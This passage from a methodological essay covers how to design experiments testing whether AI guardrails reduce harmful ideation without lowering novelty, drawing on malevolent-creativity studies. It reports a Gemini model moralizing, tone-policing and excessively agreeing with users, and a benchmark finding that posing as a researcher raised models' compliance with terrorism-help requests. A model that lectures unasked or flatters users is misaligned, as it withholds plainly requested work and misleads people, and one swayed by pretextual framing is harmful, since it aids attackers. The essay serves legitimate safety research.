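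A system prompt needs more care because it usually serves several purposes. The toy shop's prompt may tell the assistant to be cheerful and brief as well as to suggest only gifts suitable for young children. If the experimenters delete the whole prompt, they also remove the instructions about cheerfulness and brevity. They should replace only the safety instructions with neutral ones of about the same length. Otherwise, a loss of novelty might come from the model having more instructions to follow.

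The model keeps its own safety training whether the filter is on or off. If it refuses a request for revenge in both conditions, the experiment will show no difference. This would mean that the filter adds little for that model and task, but a permissive model might still benefit from it a great deal. It also wouldn't show that guardrails in general do nothing, since the "unconstrained" model's safety training is itself a guardrail.

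### Steering without refusing

Guardrails can change people's ideas without blocking anything. A model might help with a villain's speech but soften it, or end an otherwise amoral story with a lesson. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) looked for this behaviour in 24 writing sessions with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They combined four literary forms, such as folktales and novels, with six subjects, three sensitive (such as a serial killer) and three harmless (such as making breakfast).

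In each session, the three researchers sent messages designed to provoke particular behaviours. To test for moralizing (unrequested moral commentary), they said they wanted the hero to realise that lying was the only way to save the day. To test for tone policing (attempts to soften the emotional tone), they asked for a character's dialogue in slang. They then judged every session independently and went by the majority. They found moralizing in six of the 24 sessions (25.0 percent) and tone policing in five (20.8 percent). Their agreement was 0.446 for moralizing and 0.630 for tone policing, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so tone policing seems easier to recognise.

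Moralizing was more common with the harmless subjects (42 percent of sessions) than with the sensitive ones (8 percent). Li and colleagues suggest that the model was more cautious and brief with sensitive subjects, which left less room for moralizing. With only 12 sessions of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a brainstorming tool could offer a narrower range of ideas on requests that need no guardrail.

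Li and colleagues say such behaviours are often by-products of safety alignment, but their experiment can't establish this because it had no unconstrained model. The moral lessons in folktales may instead come from folktales in the model's training data. Their messages to the model also invited the behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The most frequent problem was excessive agreement with the user, which appeared in 91.7 percent of sessions, although agreement between the judges on it was poor (0.111). Excessive agreement could weaken a guardrail, since a model that praises every suggestion may also praise a harmful one.

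A count of refusals would have missed both the moralizing and the tone policing. The researchers therefore also need to record softened and moralizing answers from both models, to harmful and harmless requests alike.

### Checking the pair before the experiment

However researchers obtain the two models, they should give both a harmless test of ordinary skills such as reading comprehension and following instructions. If one model writes ten ideas when asked for ten and the other tends to stop at four, the number of harmful ideas will differ even if the guardrail does nothing. Equal scores are reassuring but don't prove that the models are equally inventive, because West and Potts found that models with better scores on common tests tended to do worse on their tests of unpredictability.

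The sampling settings need to match too, because a difference in temperature could look like an effect of the guardrail. But the same temperature can suit one model better than another. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every version, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Researchers can run the comparison twice, once with identical settings and once with each model's recommended settings, and should report any change in the result. Raising the temperature is unlikely to make up for a real loss of novelty, since *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* notes that it adds more incoherence than novelty.

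Length is easier to control, because the instructions can ask for a fixed number of ideas of one or two sentences each. This makes the ratings fairer, but it would hide the effect of a guardrail that works by making answers shorter and less detailed, so it's worth keeping some answers of natural length too. Karouzos and colleagues found, however, that length didn't explain which of their models were more diverse.

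The most important check is whether the guardrail changes the model's responses on the task. Psychologists call this a manipulation check, a test of whether what the experimenters meant to vary did vary. Before recruiting people for the main experiment, the researchers should send the exact task prompts to both models many times and count the refusals, warnings and softened answers. They should include the follow-up messages that people typed in a small pilot, since few users stop at the first request. If the task is a mild prank, both models may help without objection. The experiment would then compare two nearly identical conditions, and a finding of equal harm would not show whether the guardrail works on worse requests.

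The manipulation check has to measure the model's behavior, separately from the main result, which is how harmful people's final ideas are. If the constrained model refuses often but people still come up with ideas as harmful as those from the unconstrained model, that is an important finding about the guardrail. Researchers who used the harmfulness of the final ideas as their manipulation check would mistake this finding for a failed setup and discard it.

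Testing the guardrail at more than two strengths would make the evidence more convincing. A filter often has an adjustable threshold, and a system prompt can be more or less strict. If harm falls steadily as the guardrail gets stronger, an accidental difference between two models is less likely to explain the result. A moderate setting might also remove most of the harm while reducing novelty only slightly, which a comparison of the two extremes would miss. Researchers can't assume the effects of intermediate settings. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened a penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to its more diverse starting point, diversity fell further instead of recovering.

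Testing several model families guards against the kind of accident that the Qwen result illustrates. It also costs more, especially with human participants. A reasonable compromise is to test many models without people, then run the human experiment on two or three that responded differently.

Researchers also need to record which models they used, because companies sometimes update chatbots without announcing it and may withdraw a preview version like the one Li and colleagues tested. The record should include each model's full version name, the dates, the system prompt, the filter, the sampling settings and every answer the models gave. If both conditions run over the same days, with participants assigned to them at random, an unannounced update to a shared model will at least affect both groups. If the models come from different companies, an update may change only one of them during the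 study, and the dated answers may be the only way to notice.

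## Choosing the task and the comparison groups

Once researchers have a suitable pair of models, they have to decide who thinks up the ideas, what problem to set and which groups to compare. A poor choice can hide the effect of a guardrail. For example, if hardly anyone suggests anything harmful even with the unconstrained model, the guardrail has almost nothing to reduce.

### A model alone or a person with a model

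In the simpler design, researchers give the task directly to the model many times and rate its ideas. This is cheap enough to do with dozens of models, and no participant has to read a harmful answer. In the other design, people do the task with the model's help, and raters score what they finally write. This takes longer and costs more, but the scores also reflect how people use the model's suggestions.

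How much people adopt a model's ideas can vary a lot. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), some participants saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for unusual uses of an everyday object. These ideas averaged 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas the same participants submitted, so people evidently didn't just copy them. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), a chatbot rewrote people's ideas for new uses of car parts. Participants simply accepted the new version in 90 percent of the 20 conversations that the researchers examined closely.

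A guardrail that made suggestions milder might have little effect on people who prefer their own ideas and a large effect on people who accept whatever the chatbot writes. A test of the model alone would not show this difference.

### An audit of 27 models

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark is a large test of models working alone. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, ran the pilot, which its director, Adam Hadley, described in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on its list. Each request was a single message with no follow-up. All the requests were in English, according to Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

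The team wrote each request in three versions. One stated an intention to cause harm, one mentioned no specific harm, and one presented the user as a researcher. The models complied with 17 percent of the requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42 percent when it was research.

The team also estimated uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Software ran equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The team then graded the difference between these results and the model's answer. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a search would return.

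These figures measure whether the models gave usable help, not what ideas they came up with. The team didn't rate how unusual the answers were, so an entirely conventional answer could count against a model. A model could also refuse every request in the benchmark and still suggest something cruel when someone asks for a prank on a rival team. Because all the requests were harmful, the pilot can't show whether the models' guardrails make them less inventive at harmless work.

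In the CTC Sentinel article, Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because real users don't stop at one message. That is plausible for a persistent user of one of these models, but the averages also depend on which models and topics the team chose. Two of the 27 models were versions without safety training, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but a far smaller share on some other topics. Because results can vary this much by topic, an ideation experiment with only one scenario could be misleading, so it is better to use several.

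The stated reason for a request can also affect the results of experiments with people. Psychologists usually tell participants that a revenge task is hypothetical. If participants tell the chatbot this, they may get more help than someone who openly means harm, and the experiment would then underestimate the guardrail's effect on requests that state a harmful intent. Researchers should keep every message participants write so they can check how often this happens.

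### Tasks that bring out harmful ideas

The mildest kind of task asks participants for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick. It doesn't ask for harmful uses, but some people suggest using the brick as a weapon. The theory article *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* points out that such answers are rare and that the task includes little of what provokes harmful ideas in real life. An experiment on guardrails that used this task would therefore need a great many participants to find a difference in harmful ideas.

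Awkward social problems are more useful. In one from the theory article, people decide what to do when they don't want to attend a close friend's wedding but are in town. The instructions don't call for harm, but the situation gives people a reason to consider it.

Tadik and colleagues gave 217 students three disturbing problems, such as a hostile manager who misrepresents their work, and three that were more neutral, such as telling a friend that a meal tastes bad. The students had three minutes for each problem. On average, each student gave 1.61 answers that were both harmful and original across the three disturbing problems, compared with 0.77 across the three neutral ones. Even on the disturbing problems, students averaged only about one such answer for every two problems.

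Tadik and colleagues attribute the difference to social context, but the two sets of problems also differed in form. The disturbing ones asked for solutions, while the neutral ones asked for different ways of making a blunt remark. All the students also did the disturbing problems first and then filled in a questionnaire about their moral behaviour before doing the neutral ones, which may have made them more careful to avoid harmful answers. The neutral problem about the meal still produced 0.42 harmful answers per person, not significantly fewer than any of the disturbing problems. Researchers who need a harmless task should first test whether it produces harmful answers.

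Revenge stories that explicitly ask for ways to retaliate produce far more harmful ideas. *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020) asked 105 people, most of them students, to imagine four unfair situations, such as a roommate throwing a party during exam season. They had three minutes per situation to think of as many original ways as possible to get back at the wrongdoer. Of their ideas, 91.2 percent were at least slightly harmful.

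The instructions asked for harm, so this percentage is weak evidence of how vengeful the participants were. The theory article mentions a study in which police officers working in a maximum-security prison did better at such a task than the inmates, perhaps because they had seen so many other people's schemes. Some participants in these studies write that they will not think of anything unethical. Researchers should count such answers in every group, including people without AI, because otherwise they may attribute to the guardrail restraint that people already had.

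Tasks about a rival group, like the prank task from NCITE, involve group loyalty as well as personal grievance. *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism?* tested whether people who feel close to their own group have more harmful ideas about outsiders, especially if they are hostile to the outsiders or the outsiders have provoked them. Results from 307 undergraduates partly supported this. A rival-group task may therefore work better with groups that people care about than with teams invented for the experiment.

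Revenge and prank tasks are probably the most practical for testing guardrails, because they produce plenty of harmful ideas and include an open request for the guardrail to respond to. A few awkward social problems would be worth adding to test for harm that arises without such a request.

### How provocation changes the result

People have more harmful ideas when someone has just treated them badly, even if no AI is involved. In the brick and negotiation experiments in *Why Social Threat Motivates Malevolent Creativity* (Baas and colleagues, 2019), the threat came from a game in which another player might exploit the participants. The first experiment had 113 participants and the second had 79. In a similar experiment described in the theory article, people randomly assigned to be socially excluded later had more harmful ideas for revenge against targets who had no part in the exclusion.

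The effect doesn't require a dramatic threat. In a 1999 experiment that Tadik and colleagues summarise, students put a list of names in alphabetical order for the chance to earn up to six lottery tickets. Half received all six and half received none, and those with none then produced more harmful ideas. *Creativity for Deliberate Harm* also reports two laboratory experiments in which cues in the situation predicted harmful ideas beyond what differences between people predicted.

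These results mean that both model groups need exactly the same story, instructions and provocation. Even then, the constrained model may provoke participants further, since someone who has just imagined an unfair neighbour may feel slighted again if the chatbot lectures them. This is a real effect of the guardrail, and it could partly cancel the benefit of withholding harmful suggestions.

Threat may also affect harmless ideas. People under greater threat had fewer ideas unrelated to threat in the brick experiment, but not in the negotiation experiment. Researchers who want to measure harmless novelty should therefore avoid giving the harmless task straight after a provocation.

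### Realism and safety

More realistic tasks are usually riskier. Asking participants to plan a prank is fairly safe, but a prank has little in common with what worries counterterrorism researchers. Asking for attack plans would be more realistic, but it would produce plans, some of them possibly usable, and give participants practice in making them. An unconstrained model adds to the danger because it may supply information that neither the participants nor the researchers had before.

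The human studies described here used only mild scenarios, involving everyday grievances and fictional rivals. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues had ethics committee approval and written consent from their participants. They also told participants that the task was hypothetical and that they could include ideas they would never act on. They did this to make people less reluctant to write down harmful ideas, but it also makes the task less like real life. As the theory article notes, people may produce such ideas to please the experimenter, or because playing with taboo ideas is fun when it can't have consequences.

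Provoking people for real is less artificial, but it means treating them badly. The students who got no lottery tickets had been led to expect a fair reward. Researchers who provoke people this way should explain it afterwards and let them withdraw their answers.

An experiment with an unconstrained model needs further precautions. The manipulation check will show how bad the model's answers can get, so the researchers can choose a task where even the worst answer is fairly mild. They can also put the same filter for extreme content on both versions. The experiment would then test only what the guardrail adds to that filter, but the added safety seems worth that limitation. The consent form should warn that the assistant may suggest offensive or harmful things, without revealing which version a person will get. Afterwards, the researchers can publish the ratings and restrict access to the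 ideas.

### Which groups to include

Each comparison group rules out a different explanation for the results.

| Group | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| No AI | People would have had the same ideas anyway |
| Web search | Any source of information would have had the same effect |
| Unconstrained model | Using a chatbot changed the ideas, whether or not it had the guardrail |
| Constrained model | None by itself, since this is the version under test |
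| Both models on a matched harmless task | The guardrail makes the model less inventive at everything |

Testing whether the guardrail reduces harm requires at least two groups doing the harmful task, one with the unconstrained model and one with the constrained model. A third group without AI is needed to test whether the guardrail only undoes harm that the chatbot itself adds, which Hunter and Elson's abstract leaves open. In an invented example, ideas average 3.0 for harm without AI, 3.6 with the unconstrained model and 3.0 with the constrained one, so the guardrail only undoes the added harm. If the averages were 3.0, 3.0 and 2.4 instead, ideas would be less harmful with the constrained model than without AI. The two models differ by 0.6 in both cases, so comparing only the models can't distinguish them.

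A web-search group is a more realistic baseline than a notepad-only group, because most people outside a laboratory can search the web. It also lets the researchers measure uplift with real people. The benchmark's software estimated what a competent person could find, but actual participants may search badly or give up. The researchers need to turn off any AI-written summaries in the search engine, because otherwise this group would also be using a language model.

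The same problem affects the group without AI, because online participants can open a chatbot in another window. Maier and colleagues excluded two people who admitted to unauthorised AI use, but others may have used it without admitting it. Running the experiment in a laboratory would prevent most of this.

### Crossing the guardrail with the task

To find out whether a guardrail reduces novelty where people want it, researchers can test each model on both a harmful task and a harmless one of the same form and difficulty. People might read the same story about a rival team, then think up either a prank against it or a surprise its members would enjoy. Two models and two tasks make four groups, which is called a 2 x 2 design. NCITE's planned experiment uses this design.

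The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task and rating | Unconstrained model | Constrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task, harm | 3.2 | 2.3 | -0.9 |
| Harmful task, novelty | 3.4 | 2.8 | -0.6 |
| Harmless task, novelty | 3.5 | 3.4 | -0.1 |

Here the guardrail reduces harm and makes answers to the harmful task less novel, but has little effect on answers to the harmless task. The interaction measures how much the guardrail's effect depends on the task. For novelty, it is the effect on the harmful task minus the effect on the harmless one, or -0.6 - (-0.1) = -0.5. If the guardrail had lowered novelty by 0.6 on both tasks, the interaction would be zero, and the guardrail would seem to make the model's ideas less novel in general.

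However, an interaction doesn't prove that the guardrail preserves harmless novelty. If novelty fell by 1.1 points on the harmful task and 0.6 on the harmless one, the interaction would again be -0.5, but a company with a brainstorming tool would have lost 0.6 points of novelty. The researchers should therefore compare the difference on the harmless task directly with the largest loss they decided beforehand to accept.

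The interaction is less informative for harm, because harmless tasks should produce almost no harmful ideas with either model, which leaves the guardrail little to reduce. Rating those ideas for harm is still worthwhile, because a few may be unintentionally dangerous.

The interaction is also harder to estimate than a single difference, because chance affects all four averages. With groups of equal size and similar variation, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so the same precision requires about twice as many people per group.

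The two tasks have to be well matched for a comparison between them to be meaningful. If the harmless task is so easy that everyone gives the same few answers, there is no novelty to lose, and the guardrail will appear not to reduce it. A pilot with people working without AI can show whether the two tasks produce similar numbers of ideas and similar novelty ratings. The story about the rival team should also be equally provoking in both versions. If only the prank version includes an insult, comparing the two models within each task is still fair, but the interaction between model and task may partly reflect the insult.

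### An example with five groups

The experiment by Maier and colleagues is a good model for comparing several groups at once, although it didn't test a guardrail. They randomly assigned people in Britain to five groups and had usable data from 486 of them. Everyone had to find a creative new use for existing car features, such as cameras or sensors. All the chatbots ran on the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, so differences between them came from the instructions and the steps people followed.

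In the plain chatbot group, people could chat freely. In the rewriting group, they entered a short idea and the model improved it. The suggestion group got tips and revised their ideas themselves. The question group got questions and analogies to help them think further. The last group had no AI. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated every idea. Set diversity here is the average distance in meaning between each idea and the rest of its group's ideas.

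| Group | People | Idea quality | Set diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 99 | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Plain chatbot | 95 | 2.70 | 0.378 |
| Rewriting | 101 | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| Suggestions | 95 | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| Questions | 96 | 2.96 | 0.379 |

Only the rewriting and questions groups produced significantly better ideas than the group without AI. The plain chatbot group showed that access to a chatbot wasn't enough, which an experiment with only the rewriting group and the group without AI would have missed. In a guardrail experiment, a group using an unconstrained model likewise separates the effect of the guardrails from the effect of using a model.

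The rewriting group had the best ideas and the least diversity. A single overall score for creativity would have hidden this. The quality score has a similar weakness. It averages originality and usefulness, so the table can't show whether the ideas became more novel. Researchers testing a guardrail need to report novelty separately.

A guardrail experiment with about 100 people per group could easily miss a loss of novelty that a company would care about. At that size, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 0.28 standard deviations either way. The plain chatbot's estimated effect on quality was only 0.02 standard deviations, for example, but a gain or loss of a quarter of a standard deviation would also fit the data.

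Maier and colleagues also registered their hypotheses in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons. Both steps are especially useful with five groups, because there are ten possible pairs and some will probably differ by chance.

### Assigning people to groups

Researchers should assign people to groups at random. If people choose their own tool, those who want harmful ideas may choose the unconstrained model, and that group would then produce more harmful ideas even if the model had no effect.

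Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. In the study by Tadik and colleagues, men gave an average of 4.02 harmful and original answers and women 1.99, although there were only 41 men. If that gap were typical, a group with 60 percent men would average about 0.4 more such answers than a group with 40 percent men, even if the model had no effect. Randomly assigning men and women separately would prevent this imbalance.

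Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues found that general skill at producing ideas, an antagonistic personality and anger at the start of the session each independently predicted harmful creativity. Researchers can measure all three and adjust for them in the analysis. They should ask about anger before the task, as Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues did, because a refusal from the model may make people angrier. A long questionnaire about hostility is better left until the end, since it could reveal the purpose of the study.

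Researchers can't keep participants completely unaware of their group, because a refusal is hard to miss. But they can call both versions "an AI assistant", since people who are told theirs is uncensored may ask it for worse things just to see what happens. At the end, researchers can ask participants which version they think they had. The raters don't need to know anything about the groups.

People may also drop out of the groups at different rates. If the constrained model annoys the people who most want revenge and they leave, the remaining group will look milder even if the guardrail changed nobody's ideas. Researchers should report how many people left each group and when, and include any usable answers from them in the analysis.

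### Influence that outlasts the tool

Having each person use both models would save money, because people would serve as their own comparison. But the first model may still influence them when they use the second. Someone who has seen cruel suggestions from the unconstrained model can remember them, and someone the constrained model has refused may not bother to ask again.

The experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows that AI can affect people's ideas after they stop using it. They recruited 460 people to think of unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a bottle. Over three rounds, some saw a list of ideas from GPT-4o, some saw a list of strategies for having ideas, and the rest had no AI. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a final round with a new object and no help.

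During the first three rounds, originality was similar in all three groups. In the final round, people who had seen strategies were significantly less original than people who had never had AI, and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made ideas didn't differ significantly from those without AI. Kumar and colleagues also gave 640 other people word puzzles with a single right answer, and those who had received guidance again did worse on their own afterwards.

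Both final rounds came only about a minute after the help ended, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. They also didn't involve harmful ideas. Still, they are reason enough to give each person only one model. If there is too little money for that and people have to use both, half should start with each model, and the researchers should check whether the order affects the results.

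Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues gave everyone the ordinary creativity test before the revenge task, so that thoughts of revenge couldn't affect the ordinary test. The simplest way to avoid this problem in a guardrail experiment is to give each person only one task.

A guardrail experiment would also benefit from a final round without AI. People could use one of the two models on a few revenge stories and then work on a new story alone. If those who had used the unconstrained model still had more harmful ideas, the model would have changed how they approach such problems, and blocking it afterwards might not undo the effect. If the groups no longer differed, the guardrail would matter mainly while people are using the tool. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that general strategies may have more lasting effects than particular ideas, so it would be worth recording whether each model gave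 people strategies or particular ideas.

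## Rating how harmful an idea is

After participants write down their ideas, several raters usually read them and score each one numerically for harmfulness. The raters can easily disagree, because "harmful" can mean several things.

### What raters may mean by "harmful"

A rater may consider intent (whether the person proposing the idea wants to hurt someone) or severity (how badly the idea would hurt a victim if it worked). They may also consider how many people the idea would affect, how feasible it is, and how specific it is about what to do.

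Suppose two people each suggest a prank against a rival team. The first wants to tell the whole team that a match starts an hour later than it does. The second wants to get the local newspaper to print an embarrassing childhood photo of the captain.

| | Wrong start time | Embarrassing photo |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | Yes | Yes |
| Severity for each victim | Slight | Moderate |
| People affected | 15 | 1 |
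| Feasibility | Would probably work | Would probably fail |
| Specificity | One clear step | One clear step |

Raters who think about the worst-affected victim will give the photo a higher score, while raters who think about how much trouble each prank would probably cause will give the wrong start time a higher score. If their only instruction is to rate how harmful an idea is from 1 to 5, neither group is making a mistake. But if people with the constrained model mostly suggest nuisances for a whole team, and people with the unconstrained model mostly suggest humiliating one player, the guardrail could seem to reduce harm with the first group of raters and increase it with the second.

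Separate scales for severity, number of people, feasibility and specificity avoid this problem. Multiplying severity by the number of victims and the chance of success doesn't give a clear measure of expected harm, because a severity rating of 4 doesn't mean four times as much harm as a rating of 1. It's safer to choose one scale as the main measure before collecting data. Severity is probably the best choice for prank and revenge tasks, because feasibility depends on who tries the idea, which the raters don't know.

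Raters should score specificity on its own scale because a guardrail may change it without changing anything else. A constrained model might suggest embarrassing the captain without explaining how. Raters then have to imagine the rest, and some will imagine worse things than others. If the vague version gets a lower severity score, the researchers need to know that vagueness was the reason, since a determined person could fill in the details later.

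Raters hardly need a separate scale for intent, because it comes mostly from the instructions. When the task is neutral, though, they can record whether the text states a wish to hurt someone.

Recording the kind of harm also helps. In *Do Fans of Violent Stories Show a Higher Potential for Creative Harm?*, Perchtold-Stefan, Cropley and colleagues (2026) sorted revenge ideas from 160 people into five types. On average, 31 percent of a person's ideas involved damaging property, 28 percent social harm such as lies or public humiliation, 17 percent tricks, 12 percent physical harm and 11 percent threats. People who favoured property damage tended to get higher harm ratings (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while those who favoured social harm tended to get lower ones (-0.28). A guardrail that led people to suggest spreading rumours instead of damaging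 a car might therefore lower the average harm score, even though some victims would find the rumours worse.

### How psychologists score malevolent creativity

Psychologists score these ideas in several ways, and *Are the Outcomes of Creativity Always Positive?*, a 2019 commentary, argues that the field needs a consistent scoring method. The simplest method in the unusual-uses task is to count the harmful uses, but *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* points out that this count may partly reflect how many ideas a person has.

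According to the same article, Harris and Reiter-Palmon (2015), in *Fast and furious*, were the first to tell participants explicitly to take creative revenge. They rated the ideas for originality and valence (how positive or negative an idea is). *Moral Disengagement as a Main Component of Malevolent Creative Potential* (Segatta, Pozzoli and Agnoli, 2025) describes an earlier valence scale from Harris's group. Raters decide whether a solution is positive or negative, rate how strongly from 1 to 6, and then revise their scores by consensus. If researchers calculate agreement after this revision, they will overstate how closely the raters' original scores matched.

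Valence isn't quite the same as harm. If a guardrail turns a harmless suggestion into a generous one, the valence score improves even though there was no harm to reduce. A guardrail that makes a chatbot kinder in general could therefore seem to prevent more harm than it does.

In the Graz malevolent creativity test, which Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues introduced with their four revenge stories, raters score harm and originality separately, each from 1 to 4. On the harm scale, 1 means slightly malevolent, such as talking badly about someone, and 4 means highly malevolent, such as bodily harm. The total score is the number of harmful ideas with an average originality rating of at least 2. In the original study, people had an average of 16.4 harmful ideas across the four stories, and 5.4 of them were original enough to count.

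The harm scale starts at slight harm, so harmless ideas get no harm rating. This suits a study of individual differences but could mislead researchers testing a guardrail. For example, a person using the unconstrained model might have four ideas rated 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 2. With the constrained model, the two mild ideas become harmless and the other two don't change. Only the two 3s are then rated, so the average rises to 3 and the guardrail appears to have increased harm. If harmless ideas were rated 0, the average would fall to 1.5.

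### Why the total score doesn't separate harm from novelty

The total score in the Graz test suits its original purpose of measuring how well people can produce ideas that are both harmful and original. But it can't show whether a guardrail reduces harm while preserving novelty, because very different effects can produce the same total. The figures below are invented averages per person.

| Condition | Harmful ideas | Average harm (1 to 4) | Total score |
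|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 16 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Guardrail that makes harmful ideas rarer | 10 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Guardrail that only makes ideas more ordinary | 16 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Guardrail that makes every idea much milder | 16 | 1.4 | 6 |

The guardrail that makes ideas more ordinary gets the same total as the one that removes six harmful ideas. The guardrail that makes every idea milder seems to have no effect, because an idea counts once whether its harm rating is 1 or 4. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues set no minimum for harm, arguing that even slightly malevolent acts, such as repeated pranks, can do a lot of damage over time.

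In the 2026 study of true-crime fans, for example, Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues found that the link between true-crime consumption and the total score depended on people's aggression and their ordinary verbal creativity. In the separate scores, the pattern involving aggression appeared in the number of harmful ideas but not in their originality, while the reverse was true of the pattern involving verbal creativity. Neither appeared clearly in the harm ratings. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that both patterns involved the same component of the score.

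A guardrail experiment should therefore report the number of ideas, their harm and their novelty separately. Researchers can still calculate the total to compare their results with earlier studies.

### Preparing the ideas and the raters

Each number on the rating scale should have a description and an example. Otherwise, one rater may reserve the top score for murder while another gives it to a ruined birthday party. For severity in a prank task, 0 could mean no harm, 1 a brief annoyance, 2 several days of upset or inconvenience, 3 lasting distress or expensive damage, and 4 physical injury or worse.

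Raters can practise on ideas from a pilot study and discuss the ones they disagree about. They should then rate the ideas from the main study independently. Each rater should rate ideas from every group. If a lenient rater saw only the constrained group's ideas, the leniency would look like an effect of the guardrail.

Segatta and colleagues hid participants' codes and listed the answers to each problem alphabetically, so that the raters couldn't tell how many ideas a person had or which came first. The raters also read all the answers to a problem before scoring any, which gave them a sense of the whole range.

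Alphabetical order works less well when some of the ideas come from a chatbot. Models tend to begin suggestions with the same few words, so an alphabetical list could put most of one model's ideas next to each other. Giving each rater a different random order avoids this and spreads the effects of raters' tiredness evenly over the groups.

The raters shouldn't know which model a person used, but the text may reveal it. An idea copied from the constrained model might include a reminder to be respectful, and a rater who recognises the style may expect the idea to be mild. Someone who isn't a rater should therefore follow a written rule to remove warnings, moral comments and stock phrases from every group's ideas, without rewording the ideas. The researchers should keep a record of the warnings, because a warning may affect whether a real user acts on the idea. An answer that contains only a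 refusal can't be rated for severity, so the researchers have to decide separately how to count it.

Asking raters to guess which model produced each idea can help check whether the blinding worked, but accurate guesses don't necessarily mean it failed. If the guardrail makes ideas milder, a rater can do well by guessing "constrained" for every mild idea. Checking whether raters still guess correctly among ideas with the same severity score is a better test.

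### How many raters are enough

Researchers usually measure agreement on such scales with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the ideas. If V is the variance between ideas and E is the variance from raters' disagreements, then for one rater:

r = V / (V + E)

An r of 0.4 means that 40 percent of the variation in a single rater's scores reflects the ideas. Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel out. With k raters, the error variance falls to E / k, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + E / k). Writing this in terms of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

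reliability of k raters = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

With r = 0.4, three raters give a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and five give 2.0 / 2.6, or 0.77. Ten would give 0.87, so each additional rater helps less than the one before. Noise in the ratings makes effects look smaller. If the guardrail truly lowered harm by 0.50 standard deviations, the measured difference would be about 0.41 with three raters and 0.44 with five.

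Recent studies report much better agreement than in this example.

| Study | Raters | ICC for harm | ICC for originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, original test | 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Segatta and colleagues | 2 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues, true-crime study | 4 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater or of the average of all the raters, and the difference can be large. If the 0.88 from the original test describes the average of four raters, the formula gives only about 0.65 for a single rater. Researchers who expected 0.88 from one rater would then get less reliable ratings than they had planned for.

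Both Graz studies used the "consistency" version of the ICC, which ignores whether some raters are stricter than others. That is fine when everyone rates every idea. If each rater sees only some of the ideas, differences in strictness add noise to the ratings, and the researchers should report the "absolute agreement" version, which counts those differences as error.

The ICC also depends on how much the ideas vary in harmfulness. If the variance between ideas (V) and the variance from rater error (E) are both 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the constrained model produces only mild ideas, V might fall to 0.25, and the ICC would then fall to 0.2 even with E still at 1. A low ICC in only the constrained group therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless.

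A person's harm score can vary from one story to the next, even when raters agree. In the original Graz test, the raters agreed well, but the consistency of people's harm scores across the four stories was only 0.66. Someone may have a vicious idea about an unfair neighbour and a mild one about a noisy roommate. Giving each person more stories, rather than adding a fifth rater, helps with this.

Neither remedy helps with an error that all the raters share. If everyone on the panel overrates the harm of ideas that mention weapons, their ratings will agree closely but still be too high.

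### How harm and novelty affect each other's ratings

Some evidence suggests that judgments of harm and creativity share such errors. In *Layperson perceptions of malevolent creativity*, Cropley, Kaufman and colleagues (2014) gave 626 people four hypothetical situations and 43 possible actions. Participants' ratings of malevolence fell into five levels, from legal acts to illegal violence. People saw morally ambiguous actions as more creative, and perceived creativity didn't simply rise or fall with malevolence. According to *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, the participants also rated illegal violent acts as more creative than illegal nonviolent ones.

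This may be a bias, but the violent actions on the list may also have been more unusual. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary either how violent or how unusual the actions are while keeping the other fixed.

Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino (2017) came closer to doing this in *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion*. In their first study, 247 law students read about a cashier who steals $50 from a large shop. In one version the cashier takes the money from the till, and in the other the cashier covers the theft with a fake return. The shop loses the same amount either way. Students rated the fake return as more creative and slightly less unethical (6.42 against 6.71 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations). They also recommended a milder punishment for it. The researchers suggest a halo effect,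 in which admiration for an act's cleverness influences moral judgment of it.

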